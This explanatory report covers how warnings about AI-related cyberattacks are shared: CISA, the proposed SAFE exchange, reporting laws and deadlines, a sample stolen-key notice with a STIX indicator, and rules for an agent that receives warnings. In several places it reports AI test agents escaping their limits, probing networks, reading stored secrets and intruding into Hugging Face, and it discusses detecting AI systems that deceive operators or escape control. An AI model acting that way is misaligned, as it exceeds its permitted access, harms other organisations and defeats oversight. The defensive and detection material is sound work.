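The playbook describes how companies can voluntarily tell CISA and its partners about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. CISA (2025) lists what it covers, including the protections for shared information and how the agency handles reports. The plan depends on having people to receive those reports, and CISA has been getting weaker. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the administration had hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that public discussions of the president's new AI task force had left CISA out.

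Government warnings about AI-driven attacks go out as ordinary advisories. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that CISA recently warned of attackers using AI agents against federal agencies and critical infrastructure. *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post, describes an FBI advisory of 13 November about ARTEX, the tool whose agent got into WorkOS. The FBI warned that attackers using ARTEX sometimes went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX had been out since July, and WorkOS had caught its intruder two weeks before the advisory. Such a bulletin helps a company prepare but doesn't alert it to an intruder already in its systems.

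### SAFE and the value of near misses

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of AI incidents in confidence and turn them into advice. An alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations published the draft proposal on 4 August, weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Hugging Face helped to write it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report.

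The proposed SAFE initiative is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports from people in aviation. This model suits AI agents because many of their failures don't come from a flaw that can be patched. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails.

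Under the SAFE draft, a near-miss report on OpenAI's alert of Saturday 27 June, about agents probing its internal network, would have been due by Thursday 2 July. That was a week before the agents' first recorded action against Hugging Face. A report due within four business days can therefore warn of the next attack, though it can't stop the one it describes. Hugging Face would have learned that test agents at another company were getting past their limits, but the report would not have given it an address or credential to block. This assumes that OpenAI's on-call staff would have thought the episode worth reporting.

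Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member of the alliance in August. Without them, the exchange would lack two of the companies whose agents had recently broken out of tests. When the alliance later moved to the Linux Foundation, Techzine described SAFE as still to come.

### Proposals for watching from outside the companies

Hersman's fusion centre would address a different shortage, the lack of government intelligence reaching AI developers. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and let them return on 30 June. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) blames the confusion on a lack of standard procedures and shared facts, and argues for more structured cooperation. Three think tanks have made similar proposals. Hersman is mostly worried about people misusing powerful models, particularly in biology, where much of the information about threats is secret.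 A centre built for that might tell a developer who wants to abuse its model, and perhaps who wants to steal it, but nobody has yet shown how it would pass on an alert outside working hours.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) also consider whether outsiders could notice an AI system operating beyond human control without help from its developer. They interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave. They would start with conversations that users publish, signs of unexpected connections or copying between computers, and gaps between what a system reports to its operators and what it does.

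Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the most revealing records belong to the companies. Spotting unexpected connections or copying is one of their three priorities, but they rate its feasibility as low unless regulators get access to private data. They also wrote that nobody had confirmed a real incident on which to test the method.

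The July intrusion came a few weeks later and would make a good test. One of their favoured signals, traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, would probably have shown nothing, since OpenAI's agents were using OpenAI's models on its own systems. The agents did leave commands and stolen data on public websites, but an outsider would have had to pick them out from ordinary uploads. The sites' operators were much better placed to notice them.

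### What the law requires, and by when

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
| EU's NIS2 directive, applied through national laws | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | Early warning in 24 hours and notification in 72 hours of becoming aware; final report a month after the notification | National authority or incident response team |
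| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office |
| US critical-infrastructure rule, not yet in force | A substantial incident at a covered company | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |

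Reporting rules also differ in which incidents they cover. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Secretly copying the weights would not, by itself, meet any of these conditions. The EU code counts theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that signed the code would have to report it within five days. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

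NIS2 comes closest to an alarm. In its early warning, a company has to state little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The authority should reply within 24 hours where possible. If a significant threat may affect customers, the company must also tell them what they can do about it. The listed sectors include cloud services and data centres but not AI development.

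Most US companies do not yet have a general federal duty to report cyber incidents. CISA proposed the CIRCIA rule, which would create one, in April 2024. It missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (Mondaq) cites CISA's estimate that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations. The furniture retailer would probably be exempt as a small business.

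Outsiders can't easily tell whether reports under these laws have warned anyone. California's office is due to publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. National authorities under NIS2 send anonymised summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency every three months. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies disclosing voluntarily often took weeks or months to reveal that their agents had broken out, and sometimes did so only because independent researchers had found out. In November the task force discussed national standards for reporting such incidents.

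### Are the deadlines fast enough?

None of these deadlines is short enough to stop an attack at the company that suffers it. The shortest is 24 hours. Hugging Face's intruders went from their first command to full control of a machine in under four hours, and other attackers have stolen data in minutes.

A report might still save the next company. That requires the attacker to arrive later than

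D + S + R

where D is the time the first victim takes to detect the attack, S the time to share the warning and R the time the second company takes to react. Suppose the first victim notices after a day and the attacker moves on after three. A company that uses its full 72 hours reports on day four, a day too late, and the authority still has to pass the report on. With a 24-hour early warning, the authority hears on day two and has a day left to warn others. If the first victim contacts the second directly within ten minutes, the second has nearly two days.

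Some thefts leave more time than that. In the two cases that Wiz followed, thieves did not use stolen AI keys heavily until the fourth and seventh days. If a supplier noticed such a theft on the first day and told customers at SAFE's limit of 72 hours, the notice would arrive on about the fourth day, leaving almost no time in the first case and about three days in the second.

Faster sharing is technically easy. Since 2016 CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes signs of attacks, called indicators, between members' computers. But in 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. The service can deliver a warning within minutes only if members have something useful to send and choose to send it.

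The best-documented timely warnings of 2026 did not go through any such scheme. Wiz alerted Northflank directly, and Perplexity contacted two other victims on the day it found the attacker's server. In both cases, the organisation that saw the evidence already knew which organisations it concerned.

### A warning about twelve stolen keys

Suppose that an AI company sells access to its models, and that the furniture retailer uses one of them to sort alerts. At 02:00 one night the company notices that a single unfamiliar address has just tried the keys of 12 unrelated customers, making one small call with each. This looks like a thief testing a batch of stolen keys. The company limits each key to its owner's usual addresses, which blocks the thief without stopping the customers' work. Ten minutes later it sends the retailer this message:

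> Someone else used your API key at 01:54 UTC today, 12 January. The call came from 198.51.100.23, an address you have not used before. The same address tried 11 other customers' keys within ten minutes. We are confident the keys were stolen but do not know how. Your key now works only from your usual addresses. Please replace it, replace any other secrets stored beside it, and search your logs for this address since 1 January. To check this message, sign in as you normally do and open notice 4471. We will write again by 08:00.

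The request to replace other secrets is the most urgent part of the message. The AI company can restrict its own key, but only the retailer can cancel its order-database credential, which the thief may have found in the same file. The message also separates what the company knows from what it doesn't, and contains no link for a forger to imitate.

Programs need the same facts in fixed fields. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a widely used standard for this, maintained by the standards body OASIS. A STIX message about the address might read:

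```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f0c2a5e-7b1d-4c86-9a52-1e6d8b40f7c3",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--8c2f61d4-05ab-4e19-b7d3-62a9f0c41e58",
  "created": "2027-01-12T02:10:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2027-01-12T02:10:00.000Z",
  "name": "Address testing stolen API keys",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.23']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2027-01-12T01:50:00Z",
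  "valid_until": "2027-01-13T02:10:00Z",
  "confidence": 85
}
```

The pattern specifies what a program should search for. The confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100. The warning expires after a day because the thief will soon change address and an innocent customer may be given the old one. The identifier stays the same when others forward the message. Otherwise, a retailer that received the warning from three industry bodies could mistake one piece of evidence for three.

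The company leaves the stolen keys out of its warnings and can privately send each owner a hash of their key. This is safe for a long random key, but someone could guess a short password from its hash.

| Recipient | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 customers | Their own key's hash, the time and address of the call, what to replace | Within minutes |
| Other AI companies | The address and the pattern of single test calls | Within minutes, by machine |
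| A hosting platform that all 12 use, if there is one | The fact that the victims have it in common | Within the hour |
| The authorities | A fuller account | Before the legal deadline |
| The public | The address and the lessons | Once the customers have replaced their keys |

### What the receiving agent may do unasked

If an AI agent reads the retailer's incoming warnings at night, whether it may take an action on its own should depend on who sent the warning and how much harm the action would do if the warning were false.

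| Action | Signed by a known sender | Sender unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Search the retailer's logs for the address | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse the address until the warning expires | Yes | Only if no customer uses it |
| Page an engineer | Yes | If the search finds a match |
| Replace the AI key | Yes | After finding the notice on the company's own site |
| Cancel the order-database credential | If the log shows that someone used it from that address | The same |
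| Run a command or open a link from the message | No | No |
| Forward the warning to others | After an engineer agrees | No |

These rules can be checked against the earlier thresholds, which were odds of 1 to 500 for a page and 1 to 5 for cancelling the support agent's credential. This example uses 1 to 5 for the order database's credential too. If one unverified warning in 50 is true, the odds start at 1 to 49, which is enough for a page but not for a cancellation. If the log then shows a successful login from the listed address, and such a login is 200 times as likely when the warning is true as when it is false, the odds rise to about 4 to 1 and the agent should cancel the credential.

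Those figures would justify paging the engineers even before the search. But the search takes seconds and uses few resources, and if every unverified message triggered a page, anyone with an email account could keep waking the engineers all night.

The match has to be something that a hoaxer can't arrange. Anyone can visit the retailer's website from an address and then send a warning about that address, so a visit doesn't show that the warning is genuine. A successful login with the order database's credential would be a suitable match, because anyone who could log in that way would be a real intruder.

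The warning is text from outside the organisation, so it could contain hostile instructions like those that spread between email assistants in laboratory tests. Ordinary code should therefore read the fixed fields and reject values of the wrong type. The agent can show the free text to an engineer but shouldn't act on it.

A digital signature can verify the sender if the retailer already has the AI company's public key, for example from when it opened its account. The STIX field naming the creator is not proof by itself, because anyone can fill it in.

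### False warnings as a weapon

Someone who can send a believable false warning may be able to shut down a rival's service, distract a rival's engineers during a real attack or get an innocent company's address blocked. In November 2021 somebody exploited a badly configured FBI website to send thousands of emails about an invented cyberattack. The emails came from a genuine FBI address on the FBI's own equipment, so a recipient who checked only the sender would have believed them. Signatures have the same weakness if an intruder can use the sender's systems, and an intruder who reads stored secrets, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might find the signing key.

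Research on cooperating detection systems suggests checking a sender's record as well. *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (2011), by Carol Fung and colleagues, studies networks in which detectors at different organisations consult one another. Each detector mixes in test questions whose answers it already has, and scores the others on their replies. Recent replies count for more, so a member that turns hostile can't rely on its old reputation for long.

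A simple form of such a score is

trust = (c + 1) / (c + w + 2)

where c is the number of correct warnings and w the number of wrong ones. A newcomer scores 50%, a sender with three correct warnings and no wrong ones scores 80%, and one with 30 correct scores 97%. The formula sensibly gives little weight to a short record, but real attacks are rare, so most senders will have short records for years.

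Patient attackers can also earn a good score. Wenjuan Li, Weizhi Meng and colleagues described in 2016 how hostile members of such a network could compare the messages they receive, work out which are tests, and answer only those honestly. Earning a good score might be even easier in a warning exchange, where an attacker could send 30 accurate warnings about addresses that everyone already blocks, reach 97%, and then send a false one. Trust earned on trivial warnings shouldn't be enough to justify drastic actions, so the retailer's agent needs evidence from its own log before it cancels the database credential, however good the sender's record. This makes a false warning much less useful to an attacker but slows the response to some true ones.

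### Lawsuits, secrets and tipping off the attacker

Companies fear that a warning will become evidence against them. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's view that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 US law, partly addresses this concern by protecting companies that share signs of attacks. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but by mid-November CNA gave the expiry date as December. An official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

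Group discussions have lost some legal protection. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes CISA's new framework of industry councils, and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the framework's charter omits the liability protections of its predecessor. Without them, a company has a strong reason to stay out of general discussions of its failings. It has less reason to withhold a short notice about a customer's own stolen key, because the customer's losses, and probably its anger, grow each day the company waits.

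Secrecy is a reasonable concern too. Some technology companies hesitated to give sensitive information to the White House's cyber office in the spring, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. A central store of warnings or unpatched flaws is an attractive target, as Moussouris argued about Gold Eagle. In November intruders got into systems at the bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, according to Freedom Bunker. The bureau is part of the Treasury, which also houses Gold Eagle. It took some systems offline and gave banks that file in bulk until 30 December to submit overdue reports, but its telephone hotline still worked. Any scheme for urgent warnings therefore needs a second channel and should store as little information as possible. The AI company's message about the 12 keys, for example, names no other victim and would be of little use to a thief a day later.

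A warning can also reach the attacker, who may read the same mailing lists or already have access to a recipient's email. An intruder who knows that the defenders have noticed may delete records, hurry to copy data or change addresses. Sending the notice by a route that doesn't depend on the compromised account reduces the risk, and so does blocking access before telling anyone. The AI company restricted the keys ten minutes before it wrote to customers, and the thief's next failed call would have revealed the detection anyway. Delay is easier to justify for publication than for direct warnings, but Perplexity's four weeks were probably too long, and a few days would have been a better compromise.

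The last worry is the volume of warnings. If 500 members each share four addresses a day, every member receives 2,000. If 1% of those match harmless visits in the retailer's logs, perhaps because thousands of people share the same cloud service, its two engineers get 20 false alarms a day. Attackers who work through ordinary public websites, as the July agents did, would add to the number. Programs can do most of the sorting by removing duplicates, dropping expired warnings and alerting a person only when a listed address has done something an outsider shouldn't be able to do. A firm as small as the retailer might skip the general feed and ask its suppliers only to phone its engineer whenever they find one of its credentials in the wrong hands.
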